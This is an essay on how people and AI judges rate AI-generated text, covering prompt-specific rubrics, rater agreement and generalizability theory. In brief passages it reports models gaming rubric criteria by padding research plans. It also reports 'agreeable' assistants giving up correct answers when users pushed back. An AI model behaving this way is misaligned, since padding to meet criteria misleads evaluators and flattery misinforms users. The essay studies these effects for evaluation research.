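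The reply passes the general criterion "is concise" but fails the prompt-specific criterion "tells the caller to ring an ambulance first". The same reply would be right for a scriptwriter who asked for lines for a bystander who gets first aid in the wrong order. It would still be concise, and nobody would have written the ambulance criterion for that request.

Prompt-specific criteria let raters take account of a task they know nothing about. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) requires each criterion to contain everything a judge needs, so that the judge can work from the rubric and the response alone. Whoever writes the criteria, rather than the raters, must then decide what the user needs. If the writer misreads the request, every rater will repeat the mistake, and they may still agree closely with one another.

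### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) applies this approach to medicine. It has 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped to develop it, according to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). The physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria and gave each between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for things a reply should not do. *ExecRubrics* (2026) describes the usual way to turn such points into a score:

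$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for the criteria the reply meets}}{\text{sum of all the positive points}}$$

An invented rubric for the chest-pain question might give 10 points for putting the ambulance first, 4 for mentioning aspirin allergy, 3 for saying she should rest and 3 for saying to unlock the door for the crew. It might take away 8 for advising the man to drive her to hospital himself. The reply above gets 7 of 20 points, or 35%. The weights matter here too, because a reply that only told him to ring an ambulance would get 50%, the same as one that did everything else and put the ambulance last.

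OpenAI also had physicians check whether replies met the criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, covering 29,511 combinations of a reply and a criterion, nearly all with two verdicts. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations. Since 77% of all verdicts were "met", two physicians would agree about 65% of the time by chance, which makes kappa roughly 0.36. OpenAI reports lower agreement between physicians, 55% to 75%, probably because its measure gives the rarer "not met" verdicts as much weight as the "met" ones.

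These figures cover only 34 criteria that OpenAI applied to many conversations, such as whether a reply asks for missing information, so we can infer little from them about specific criteria like the one for the ambulance. Physicians may agree more about specific criteria. For instance, the people who scored German students' medical answers agreed more on whether an answer listed a particular diagnosis than on whether it was coherent.

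Physicians disagreed about twice as often when the user had left out information or phrased the question ambiguously (28.0% of combinations) as when nothing was uncertain (13.2%). When medical knowledge itself was uncertain, the rate was 13.4%. This fits the idea that raters disagree partly because they imagine different users. But some of the gap may come from the criteria. Physicians disagreed most about whether replies sought enough context, which matters most when context is missing. The type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

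### Criteria from specialists and the public

Some newer schemes combine both types of criteria. *HelpBench* (2026) has 450 questions about privacy, safety and security. Six researchers wrote factual criteria for each question, worth one to five points each, then added the same criteria on delivery, such as tone and simplicity, to every rubric. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), Goel, Hazra and colleagues graded research plans on ten requirements for each research goal. A plan met a requirement only if the relevant part also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting money.

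Members of the public have written criteria too. For OpenAI's *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries. Each person saw up to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and ranked four replies to each. They then rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own. After cleaning, the data had 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

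Criteria for the same prompt can conflict. When a user asked about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion ruled out religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another called for Islamic context. Hitzig and colleagues therefore also made a short version with up to four compatible criteria per prompt. This version tends to favour the majority's views.

Hitzig and colleagues tested the criteria by having 982 people rank new replies to 140 of the prompts. Individuals preferred the reply that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, and the scores matched the group's average ranking for about 75% of pairs. Both results are clearly better than chance, but the researchers did not report how well general criteria would have done on the same replies. One of the three replies to each prompt was a rewrite designed to meet more of the criteria,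 so the test partly shows whether people liked that rewrite.

A criterion can be specific to a prompt without being specific to the task. One CoVal user asks whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, and several criteria call for arguments on both sides. Such an answer suits a student who wants to understand the debate, but not a campaigner who needs a speech. The people who wrote the criteria saw the question and four replies but didn't know what the answer was for, so they had to guess, much as raters do.

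People who know a subject well can add criteria that outsiders would miss. *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026) gives the example of pictures of braille notetakers, which come with either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one. Both would be realistic, but blind participants consistently preferred to see a braille keyboard, partly because it fitted their campaign for more public investment in accessible technology.

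### When the criteria don't fit the task

Sensible general criteria can lead a judge to reject good work. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) used 160 AI responses based on source texts. Human annotators had judged half of the responses faithful to the source. An AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 81% of these faithful responses when it gave a verdict without a checklist, but only 41% when each response had to pass ten general checks for faithfulness.

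One check required that a response draw no conclusions beyond what the source directly supported. The judge failed 21 or 22 of the 40 faithful answers to questions on this check, depending on the run. Answering a question from several passages usually means combining them, which the annotators had accepted. With all ten checks, the judge passed 49% of faithful summaries but 34% of faithful answers. The criteria may affect the two tasks differently, but with 40 responses of each kind, the 15-point gap could also be chance.

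The judge is strict largely because a response must pass every check, and each check adds a chance of a false alarm, as with the 57 rules for OpenAI's models. When the judge read the same ten checks as a single paragraph and gave one verdict, it passed 75% of the faithful responses.

Criteria written for a particular task can also be wrong for it. Asgari and colleagues tested this with reports on security weaknesses in invented computer systems. Their own checks passed 96–98% of correct reports, while checks that Claude Opus 5.5 wrote for the same systems passed 2–8%. Nearly all of the AI-written checks that failed correct reports required something the task didn't, such as advice on fixing the problem. Changing the AI judge shifted the results by only a few points. The comparison favours the human-written checks somewhat, because their author knew which findings the researchers had planted.

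People also do worse with AI-written criteria. In *RubricBench* (2026), human evaluators picked the better of two replies 92.0% of the time with rubrics written by people and 61.0% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The same summaries under four sets of instructions

An older study of news summaries shows what happens when the standard changes but the outputs don't. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, had raters judge summaries of 100 articles in four ways:

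- Summary alone: raters said how much they liked the summary without seeing the article.
- With the article: raters judged whether the summary covered the article's important information.
- With a reference: raters judged how closely the content matched a reference summary that came with the article.
- Fact by fact: the researchers split the reference summary into single facts, and raters checked which of them appeared in the AI's summary.

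The facts are an early form of prompt-specific criteria, with about 11 for each article. Raters used a scale from 1 to 5 for the other three methods. These are the average scores for four AI systems:

| System | Summary alone | With the article | With a reference | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 2.74 | 0.27 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 2.93 | 0.37 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 3.07 | 0.43 |
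| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 2.84 | 0.30 |

GPT-3 came first when raters had no reference and last when they had one. Showing raters the article didn't change the ranking. In a larger comparison of 12 systems, including BART and BRIO, average scores with and without the article correlated at 0.93, while scores with the article and scores with a reference correlated at −0.25. With only 12 systems, the second correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.7 to 0.4, which is still far below 0.93.

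As in the translation study, raters who were given more context did not necessarily use it. Even when they had the article, they may have relied on their general taste. They tended to favour longer summaries with or without the article, but not when they had a reference. In a small check with four raters, a person's scores with the article correlated more strongly with their own scores without it (0.40) than with other people's scores with it (0.19).

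When raters scored each summary on its own, the reference summaries got the lowest scores, 2.85 without the article and 2.94 with it, so they did not provide the right answer either. A reference in effect narrows the task to giving particular facts briefly. A reader who wants that should prefer BRIO, while one who wants a fuller account might prefer GPT-3. Raters agreed far more about facts (an alpha of about 0.75) than about summaries judged with the article (0.22), but that doesn't show that the reader needed those facts.

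### Criteria that change as people read

People writing criteria often can't list them all before they see some outputs. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine people who build AI products try to write checks for a simple task. An AI model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. The participants could mark outputs as good or bad, choose criteria that GPT-4 suggested, and write their own.

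Five of the nine participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of mistake, or reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two first required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require this of only most items. Others had to decide how to treat hashtags, and one said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Given "#Nike", one participant wanted the model to leave Nike out, while another wanted it to list the name without the hash sign.

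People need criteria to judge outputs, but they discover those criteria by judging. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Teachers do something similar when they change a marking scheme after reading students' work. The study had only nine participants, in sessions of up to 40 minutes, so it shows that drift happens but not how common it is or how much it changes the final verdicts.

Some drift probably improves the criteria, but some may lower the standard. Deciding what to do about hashtags makes the task clearer. Changing "all" to "most" because the model often fails looks more like Parducci's effect, where people judge an item by the others they have seen. This matters when a developer compares an old model with a new one, because criteria revised in response to the old model's mistakes may be too lenient for the new one.

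A developer can have people judge a sample of outputs, revise the criteria, and then keep them unchanged while people judge a new sample. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants thought everyone should look at 20 examples first. Researchers could likewise look at two AI answers to each question when drafting HelpBench's factual criteria. If the criteria change later, raters need to judge the earlier outputs again. Otherwise, two identical replies could get different verdicts because they were judged at different times.

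### Clearer wording and human judgement

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, used five AI judges to test whether clearer wording reduces disagreement about a criterion. They found the parts of each rubric on which the judges disagreed most and had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite them without seeing any human ratings.

For news summaries, Krippendorff's alpha among the AI judges rose from 0.577 to 0.646. The judges' agreement with human experts barely changed, with Kendall's tau at 0.501 before and 0.494 after (95% interval for the change: −0.037 to 0.021). As a control, Han and Kim had the same model rewrite an equal number of other clauses, chosen at random. This had little effect on agreement among the judges, so the gain came from choosing the disputed clauses rather than from editing in general.

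A likely reason is that an editor who sees no human ratings can't tell which reading of an unclear clause the experts had in mind. Choosing any reading makes the judges more consistent, but the choice may be wrong. The editor and three of the five judges were Claude models, so those judges may have shared the editor's reading. Clarification had no reliable effect on medical replies from HealthBench or on a set of ordinary conversations, but in HealthBench the edited criteria applied to only 15% of the items.

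Examples can show an AI judge how people interpret a criterion. Huynh and colleagues gave GPT-4o some added context and three essays that people had scored high, medium and low. Its agreement with human raters on the quality of an essay's ideas rose from a tau of 0.47 to 0.55, while Llama 3.1's stayed at 0.55. Han and Kim took their examples from verdicts on which the AI judges already agreed, so the examples carried no information about the experts' judgments.

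The wording of a criterion still matters. One HealthBench criterion is met only if a reply does *not* ask the user for more information. In one of Han and Kim's trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 explained that a reply made up entirely of questions broke this rule, then marked the criterion as met. But clear wording doesn't make judges equally strict. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that AI judges gave very different scores to responses that plainly contradicted an explicit criterion.

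### What prompt-specific criteria cost

Writing criteria for every prompt takes a lot of expert time. AI models can write them cheaply. In Goel and colleagues' study, models extracted research goals and criteria from published papers. Experts approved 84% of the criteria they checked, but the human study took 225 hours. AI judges also make it cheaper to apply the criteria. RAND reports that its best AI judge matched or beat a small group of non-expert human graders and cost several orders of magnitude less.

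Models can also learn to meet criteria superficially. When Goel and colleagues began training a model to meet their criteria, its research plans became much longer, since a longer plan is more likely to mention whatever a criterion asks for, so they had to limit the plans' length. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a reply could similarly touch on every criterion in CoVal without being useful to the user.

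A list of specific criteria also misses problems that its author didn't foresee. An open-ended criterion can catch these, so it can be worth keeping even if it is vague. After seeing human verdicts on 36 security reports, an AI editor added a check for whether a report mentioned every other real weakness in the system. The rubric then caught every report that left out a weakness the rubric's author hadn't planned for. When Asgari and colleagues had AI models review the rubric without human verdicts, the models removed that check as too vague, and the rubric caught only 8–25% of those reports.

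Scores from different rubrics are also hard to compare. A model that scores 60% on medical questions and 80% on slogans isn't necessarily better at slogans, because the medical criteria may be harder to meet. Hitzig and colleagues note that replies tend to score lower when a prompt has more criteria. Developers can still compare two models on the same prompts, but to compare tasks they need a shared measure, such as one overall question asked about every output. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) mentions a project that grouped HealthBench's criteria into 29 shared ones, though a shared criterion is unlikely to cover details such as when to call an ambulance.

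### How to test whether the task matters

If hedged replies score well under a medical rubric and badly under a slogan rubric, the difference may come from the rubrics. To test whether the task itself changes the effect of hedging, a study needs to give raters the same outputs and the same rating question while varying what the outputs are for.

This takes texts that could serve either purpose. For example, raters could see either "This tea may help some people sleep" or "This tea helps you sleep". Some would learn that the sentence answers a patient who asked a clinic about insomnia, others that it is a slogan for the packet, and a third group would learn nothing about its purpose. All of them would rate how acceptable it is from 1 to 5. If $H$ is the average rating of the hedged sentence minus that of the plain one, the interaction is

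$$I = H_{\text{medical}} - H_{\text{slogan}}$$

If raters are just harsher about slogans, both sentences' scores drop by the same amount and $I$ stays at zero. In the invented scores for hedging, $I$ is 1.2 − (−1.9) = 3.1. The effect reverses only if $H$ is also above zero for one task and below zero for the other.

The study would need many pairs of texts, several tasks of each kind, and enough raters to distinguish the interaction from noise. Each rater should learn only one purpose, because someone who rates the same sentence as medical advice and then as a slogan can guess what the researchers are looking for. Raters who don't learn the purpose should read unrelated background of the same length, as in the Wikipedia experiments. A second group with identical information would show how much the ratings change by chance. Half the raters in each group should also get a checklist of general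 questions, to separate the effect of knowing the task from the effect of reading more carefully.

Having another group rate the same texts could show whether written criteria can replace knowledge of the task. These raters would get criteria for medical advice or for slogans without learning what the sentence was for. If the criteria capture what matters about the task, their ratings should show about the same interaction as the ratings of people who know the purpose but have no criteria.

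## How far raters of AI text agree, and what their ratings predict

A study of hedged and plain sentences would need to set the number of tasks and the number of raters per sentence. Adding raters reduces the effect of individual tastes and mistakes, but it can't show how a system would do on untested tasks. Researchers can estimate how much error comes from the raters and how much from the tasks by using generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and others set out in 1972.

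### Error from raters and error from tasks

Suppose a team wants to rank several AI systems by the average quality of their replies, and every rater scores every system on every task. The scores vary for several reasons, and the theory gives each one a variance, a measure of spread:

- $V_s$ is the variance between the systems' average quality, which the team wants to measure.
- $V_{st}$ is the interaction between systems and tasks. A system may do better on some tasks than its average would predict, and worse on others.
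- $V_{sr}$ is the interaction between systems and raters. Someone who likes warm replies will favour a warm system on every task.
- $V_e$ is the residual, which covers everything else, such as slips and one rater's opinion of one particular reply.

Raters also differ in how strict they are, but the formula leaves this out because it doesn't affect the ranking. With $n_t$ tasks and $n_r$ raters, the reliability of the systems' average scores is

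$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_s}{V_s + \dfrac{V_{st}}{n_t} + \dfrac{V_{sr}}{n_r} + \dfrac{V_e}{n_t n_r}}$$

The following figures use invented variances of 0.30 for systems, 0.40 for the system-task interaction, 0.10 for the system-rater interaction and 0.60 for the residual:

| Tasks | Raters | Ratings per system | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.21 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.60 |
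| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.84 |

Adding nine tasks helps more than adding nine raters, though either way each system needs ten ratings. With a single task, even an unlimited number of raters couldn't raise reliability above 0.43 (0.30 divided by 0.70), because they would all be judging the same unrepresentative task. The best use of ten ratings per system would be ten tasks with a different rater for each. This would raise reliability to 0.73, because differences between raters would average out along with differences between tasks.

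Real systems do have different strengths. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had professionals compare AI systems' work with that of human experts on tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-5 did better on plain text, while Claude Opus 4.1 did better on files such as PDFs and presentations. (Text tasks also tend to come from different occupations, so the format may not be the cause.)

Whether variation between tasks counts as error depends on how the system will be used. A clinic that wants a system only to answer patients doesn't need to know how well it writes slogans, so it should test the system on many patients' questions and ignore other tasks.

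Telling raters the task can change the variances. A rater who doesn't know the task and always assumes it is a slogan will mark down a system that hedges, which adds to $V_{sr}$. A rater who assumes a different task each time adds to $V_e$. Once raters know the task, these differences should depend on the task and add to $V_{st}$ instead. If 0.20 of the residual moved to $V_{st}$ in the example, reliability with one task and ten raters would fall from 0.39 to 0.32, even though every rating would be better informed. A team might blame the context for this drop, but the remedy is to use more tasks.

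A large $V_{st}$ doesn't prove that raters apply different standards to different tasks, because a system may write better about medicine than about advertising.

### Tests of pupils, sailors and marines

Researchers have only recently begun to apply the theory to AI, according to *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), but they have used it on tests of people for decades. Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, analysed practical tests from schools and the US military. Pupils worked out which paper towel soaked up the most water, sailors read gauges in a ship's engine room, and marines did jobs such as setting up a helicopter landing zone. The people tested take the place of the AI systems in the formula:

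| Who took the test | Variation due to person-task interaction | Reliability with one task and one rater | Tasks needed for a reliability of about 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils, science | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Pupils, maths | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| Pupils, California science test | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinists | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine riflemen | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

In all five tests, the main source of error was that people who did well on one task often did badly on another. Raters added almost no error. Shavelson and colleagues concluded that one well-trained rater may be enough, but that a test needs many tasks.

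The finding about raters probably doesn't carry over to AI text. In the military tests, retired non-commissioned officers marked each step of a task as right or wrong, which left little room for taste. Someone judging whether a reply is good has no such steps to check. The finding about tasks is more likely to apply, since AI systems are also better at some tasks than others.

Part of what looked like a task effect depended on when the pupils were tested. When 26 of the pupils did two science tasks in May and again in October, 32% of the variation came from pupils who were consistently better at one of the tasks. Another 59% came from pupils whose relative performance on the two tasks changed between May and October. That sample was small, but *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a later reanalysis by the same researchers, also found that both effects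 mattered. Most tests give each task only once, which makes it impossible to separate the two effects.

AI models create the same difficulty because their replies to the same prompt can vary in quality. With only one reply per prompt, researchers can mistake a lucky reply for a lasting strength. Patwardhan and colleagues sampled each model three times per prompt and had three people grade each sample, so their data can separate the two.

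When an AI judge does the rating, its setup adds further variation. High agreement between one judge and human raters doesn't show that the judge would agree with them as closely if given a different but equally sensible prompt. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* therefore recommends treating the prompt's wording, the choice of model and the number of runs as separate sources of error.

### Does disagreement belong to the item?

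If certain replies are hard to judge, raters should disagree about them however researchers ask the question. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 720 conversations, each with two possible replies, from a collection that Anthropic had published to train helpful and harmless assistants. The raters were 33 graduate students in computer science, with two assigned to each conversation. They scored each reply for quality from 1 to 5. At another time, the same students saw the two replies together and said which was better, if either, and by how much. The researchers deliberately left "quality" undefined in the instructions.

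Dsouza and Kovatchev worked out from the separate scores which reply each student favoured, so that they could compare the two formats:

| Agreement between two students | Separate scores | Direct choice |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 54% | 59% |
| Same answer, or at least one had no preference | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Developers often prefer pairwise comparisons because they expect more reliable answers, but neither format had a clear advantage here.

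The students disagreed strongly, by three points or more, on about 10% of items when they gave separate scores and 13% when they chose directly. These were mostly different items. The two sets scored 0.25 on a measure where 1 means complete overlap, compared with about 0.11 expected by chance. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the rating exercise than on the item.

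That may be right, but chance could explain much of the result. With only two raters per item, one careless answer can make an ordinary item look disputed, and the same student is unlikely to slip on the same item twice. Ten raters per item would make it much easier to see whether some replies divide people in both formats.

Dsouza and Kovatchev also compared each student's answers across formats. Students favoured the same reply in both formats in 60% of cases, only slightly more often than two different students agreed when using the same format. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things. However, no student repeated a format, so some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency.

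The researchers also had several AI models label the conversations, based on how predictable the replies were to each model. Pairs of models agreed much more than the students did, with a weighted kappa of 0.75 or higher. But the conversations the models disagreed about were seldom the ones the students disagreed about, so disagreement among AI judges may be a poor guide to where human raters need more context. These models had at most eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the result may not hold for today's AI judges.

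### Recent agreement figures

Studies from 2025 and 2026 report anything from weak to almost perfect agreement between raters, and much of the difference comes from what raters were asked. The GDPval graders worked in the occupation each task came from. They saw the full request and its reference files, didn't know who had produced each piece of work, and spent over an hour on a typical comparison.

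Other projects asked narrower questions. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) described one fault to people and asked whether a reply had it. *Play Favorites* (2025) had an in-house team, trained on its guidelines, score AI replies on several dimensions. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people judged how similar two AI replies were in form, in meaning and overall.

*Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people compare research ideas written by AI, which is among the most open-ended tasks raters are given. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had nine people rate 300 AI responses.

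| Study | What people judged | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Which piece of professional work is better | 71% |
| *EUDAIMONIA* | Whether a reply commits a named fault | 88.9%, kappa 0.76 |
| *Play Favorites* | Quality on set dimensions | All three raters agree in 81% of cases |
| *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* | Similarity of two replies | Alpha 0.61 for form, 0.33 for meaning |
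| *Distill, Debate, Discover* | Which research idea is better | Same answer in 44%, no contradiction in 90% |
| *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* | Ratings of AI responses | Average correlation 0.97 |

These figures are on different scales, so they can't be used to rank the studies. Raters of research ideas had the lowest percentage agreement, but they seldom chose opposite winners, and most of their mismatches involved a tie. Much of the 81% agreement could be due to chance if nearly all the scores were the same. A correlation of 0.97 between two people is unusually high for ratings of text, but it could arise if the responses ranged from plainly right to plainly wrong, because correlation rises when the items differ more.

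Raters seem to agree more about things they can see on the page. When the same people judged the same replies, alpha was much higher for form than for meaning. Bavaresco and colleagues found a similar contrast when they compared single raters with the combined verdict of all raters. Kappa was 0.74 for whether summaries were factually consistent with their sources, but 0.27 for one set of judgements about the safety of chatbot conversations.

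*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had labelled texts, using 100 texts from each. Agreement between people (alpha) averaged 0.61 in the seven studies where it was higher and 0.28 in the other seven. AI models also agreed less with people in the studies where people agreed less with each other. Low agreement between an AI judge and a human rater is therefore weak evidence against the judge unless researchers also report how well two people agree.

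Expertise and knowledge of the task don't guarantee agreement. The GDPval professionals had both and agreed on 71% of comparisons, slightly less often than the contractors who rated InstructGPT's outputs (about 73%). Physicians also disagreed on more than a fifth of the HealthBench verdicts. The GDPval comparisons may have been harder than the InstructGPT ones, though. Professionals judged 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's work to be at least as good as the human expert's, and people will split when two pieces of work are about equally good.

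### Rating the same reply twice

Some disagreement between raters arises because individual raters are inconsistent. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated only 68% of their choices after three days, and just 73.9% (34 of 46) when they had first called one answer much better. They were comparing answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, so a lack of context is unlikely to explain many of the changes.

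Two people with identical preferences who were both this inconsistent would also agree with each other only 68% of the time. Ten people are too few to give a precise figure, and GDPval's professionals may be more consistent. But agreement of around 70% doesn't necessarily mean that raters have different preferences.

The people who judged the similarity of AI replies showed nearly the opposite pattern. When they rated some pairs again after a long delay, with the two replies in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. But different people agreed poorly about how similar the replies were in meaning. Each person may have had a stable but different idea of what makes two replies mean the same thing. The repeat ratings are only suggestive, because two ratings on a five-point scale will often fall within a point of each other by chance.

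People can also fail to notice when someone switches the thing they chose, an effect called choice blindness. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) adapted an experiment on this effect to AI replies. Fifty people picked the better of two replies. Four times per person, the researchers then presented the rejected reply as the one the person had picked. Participants noticed 9% of these switches, and 39 of them noticed none.

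Some participants justified the reply they had rejected. Others didn't report a switch but gave reasons that fitted their original choice, so they probably did have a preference. Participants may have missed many of the switches because they forgot which of two unfamiliar texts was which. Still, the result is a reason to be careful with raters' written explanations, such as those Malaviya and colleagues used to argue that context makes raters rely less on style.

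AI judges also contradict themselves. *Rating Roulette* (2025) ran judges three times on the same items. On MT-Bench, a test of chatbot replies, the most consistent judge, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3% of cases.

### When more than one answer is right

A rater may rate the same text differently on different days because both ratings are reasonable. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) call this rating indeterminacy in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*. It can happen because the rater lacks context or because the instructions don't fully define what to look for. For example, a rater who doesn't know whether "This may help some people sleep" is medical advice or a slogan could reasonably judge it acceptable or unacceptable.

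Most rating forms make people pick one answer, which hides whether they consider other answers reasonable too. Guerdan and colleagues propose asking for a response set, meaning every answer the rater considers reasonable. Suppose 20% of raters think a reply is clearly toxic, 50% think it clearly isn't, and 30% could accept either label. If everyone has to choose one label, and the undecided raters split evenly, 35% will choose "toxic". If raters can select both labels, 50% will include "toxic".

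Another reply could get the same 35% from raters who are all certain of their answer, so the two replies would look identical in forced-choice ratings. But a developer who removes any reply that at least 40% of raters could reasonably call toxic would remove only the one that left some raters undecided. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the response sets can be recovered from forced choices only if the form includes a rule for undecided raters, such as choosing "maybe" when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

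The format can also change which AI judge looks best. Guerdan and colleagues tested how closely eight AI judges matched people's ratings of toxic comments. When they compared forced choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh. When they compared response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about what to remove were 30% less consistent with people's. The researchers had no response sets from people, so they estimated them from forced choices, using a range of assumptions based on how AI judges had answered in both formats. The experiment shows how much the format could matter, but the real effect depends on how people resolve these cases.

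Lu and colleagues had two annotators mark every acceptable reply in situations like the one at the coffee counter. The annotators almost never differed on whether the user's preference applied, but they agreed less about which replies were acceptable. People can evidently share an understanding of the context and still disagree about which replies suit it.

### Error and legitimate disagreement

Researchers can separate some of these causes by collecting more than one kind of rating. They can have the same people rate the same replies twice to measure how much of the disagreement comes from raters being inconsistent with themselves. They can also tell only half the raters what the task is, then compare the two groups to see how much comes from guessing the task. If raters who know the task consistently disagree, they probably differ in taste, values or knowledge.

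The invented residual of 0.60 mixes several of these causes, because a single round of ratings can't separate a rater's lasting opinion of a reply from a slip. A developer would have reason to personalise replies only if repeat ratings showed that most of the 0.60 was lasting opinion.

A person's ratings can be consistent and still be wrong. Someone who believes that antibiotics cure colds will consistently mark down an answer that correctly says they don't, so researchers need to check factual answers for accuracy. On matters of taste, there may be no single correct verdict. If half of users want a long explanation and half want one sentence, a medium-length reply could have the best average rating without being anyone's favourite.

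### Predicting what users prefer

Developers often use ratings to predict which reply a user would choose. The data in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* allow a direct test, because the raters were the users themselves. In each pair, the model wrote one answer with access to details about the user and one without. An AI judge was given the question, the details and both answers, but it correctly predicted only 59.6% of users' strong preferences. A model trained on other participants' choices correctly predicted 72.8%.

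The second figure is close to the 73.9% of strong preferences that users repeated. A perfect predictor might be right more often than that, up to roughly 85% of the time, because slips in both the original and the repeat choices lower the repeat rate.

The AI judge chose the personalised answers much more often than users did. With ordinary instructions to the model, users preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of comparisons and the other answer in 41.9%. When the instructions told the model to use personal details wherever possible, users preferred the personalised answer in 34.6% and the other in 49.3%. Even with more context about a user, a judge may not correctly predict when the user wants a reply to draw on it.

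### Approval and accuracy

Even a perfect prediction of users' approval may not help much in judging whether a reply is right. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to act as a critical assistant and as two agreeable ones, and compared them with the model's default behaviour. They told the critical assistant to judge claims on their merits and stay respectful, and the most agreeable one to support the user even if that made it less accurate.

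On general-knowledge questions without any pressure, all four versions scored between 53% and 54.3%. They differed greatly when a simulated user kept arguing for another answer. The following table also shows the results of a separate writing study:

| Assistant | Accuracy under pressure | Average improvement in writing (0–5 scale) | Average words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 81.9% | 0.34 | 14.7 |
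| Default | 59.6% | 0.29 | 8.9 |
| Agreeable | 44.7% | 0.32 | 6.7 |
| Most agreeable | 8.7% | 0.24 | 8.8 |

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions. On average, people rated the critical assistant 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the most agreeable one 4.47. They were less satisfied with the critical assistant than with any other version, and trusted it less than the default. Neither agreeable version scored significantly higher than the default.

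Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in policy debates, where there was often no correct answer for the critical assistant to defend. Their results therefore don't show that people prefer wrong answers. Someone might rate an assistant's firmness more highly if it refused to endorse a dangerous dose of medicine. The instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its willingness to disagree, so people may have disliked the way it disagreed.

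In the writing study, 198 other people drafted two emails, one about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours, and revised them after feedback from an assistant. People with the critical assistant added the most words, but the quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions of the assistant. A modest effect is still possible, because the plausible differences from the default run from about 0.13 points worse to 0.20 points better, and the average email improved by only 0.30 points.

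An AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the emails, and its errors could have hidden a difference. Naveed and Fain list the lack of human grading among their study's limitations. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe a way to check an AI grader. At least three people rate 50 to 100 of the items the AI graded, and the researcher tests whether the AI's ratings are as close to the group's as those of a randomly chosen person.

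Approval and success sometimes go together. In the experiment where people had to find their embassy, users of the friendly chatbot were both more satisfied and more successful than users of the direct one. The ratings of respect and trust that Naveed and Fain report come only from the policy discussions, so they can't show whether people who liked their assistant more also wrote better emails.

### Preference and performance on the same task

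In *A comparison of graphical and textual presentations of time series data*, Law, Freer and colleagues (2005) measured the preferences and decisions of 40 nurses and doctors from a neonatal intensive care unit on the same task. The staff viewed medical scenarios on a computer, half with a baby's physiological data shown as graphs and half with the data summarized in writing. Two experts had written the summaries to describe the data without interpreting them. For each scenario, staff chose the actions they thought appropriate from a list of 18.

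Staff chose more of the appropriate actions when they read the text than when they read the graphs, and they were just as fast. Yet most said they preferred the graphs, perhaps because staff in such units usually work with them. In a follow-up study, *When a graph is poorer than 100 words*, van der Meulen, Logie and colleagues again asked staff to choose actions based on real patients' data, this time presented as graphs, text written by experts or computer-generated text. Staff did best with the experts' text.

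Both experiments used recorded or invented cases on a screen, and staff caring for a real baby would have other information. But the design is well suited to studying AI output. Researchers could ask people which of two replies they prefer, have them use one to make a decision, and then check whether the preferred replies led to better decisions. Repeating this across tasks would show when ratings of tone, length or caution predict success and when they mostly reflect what people like to read.
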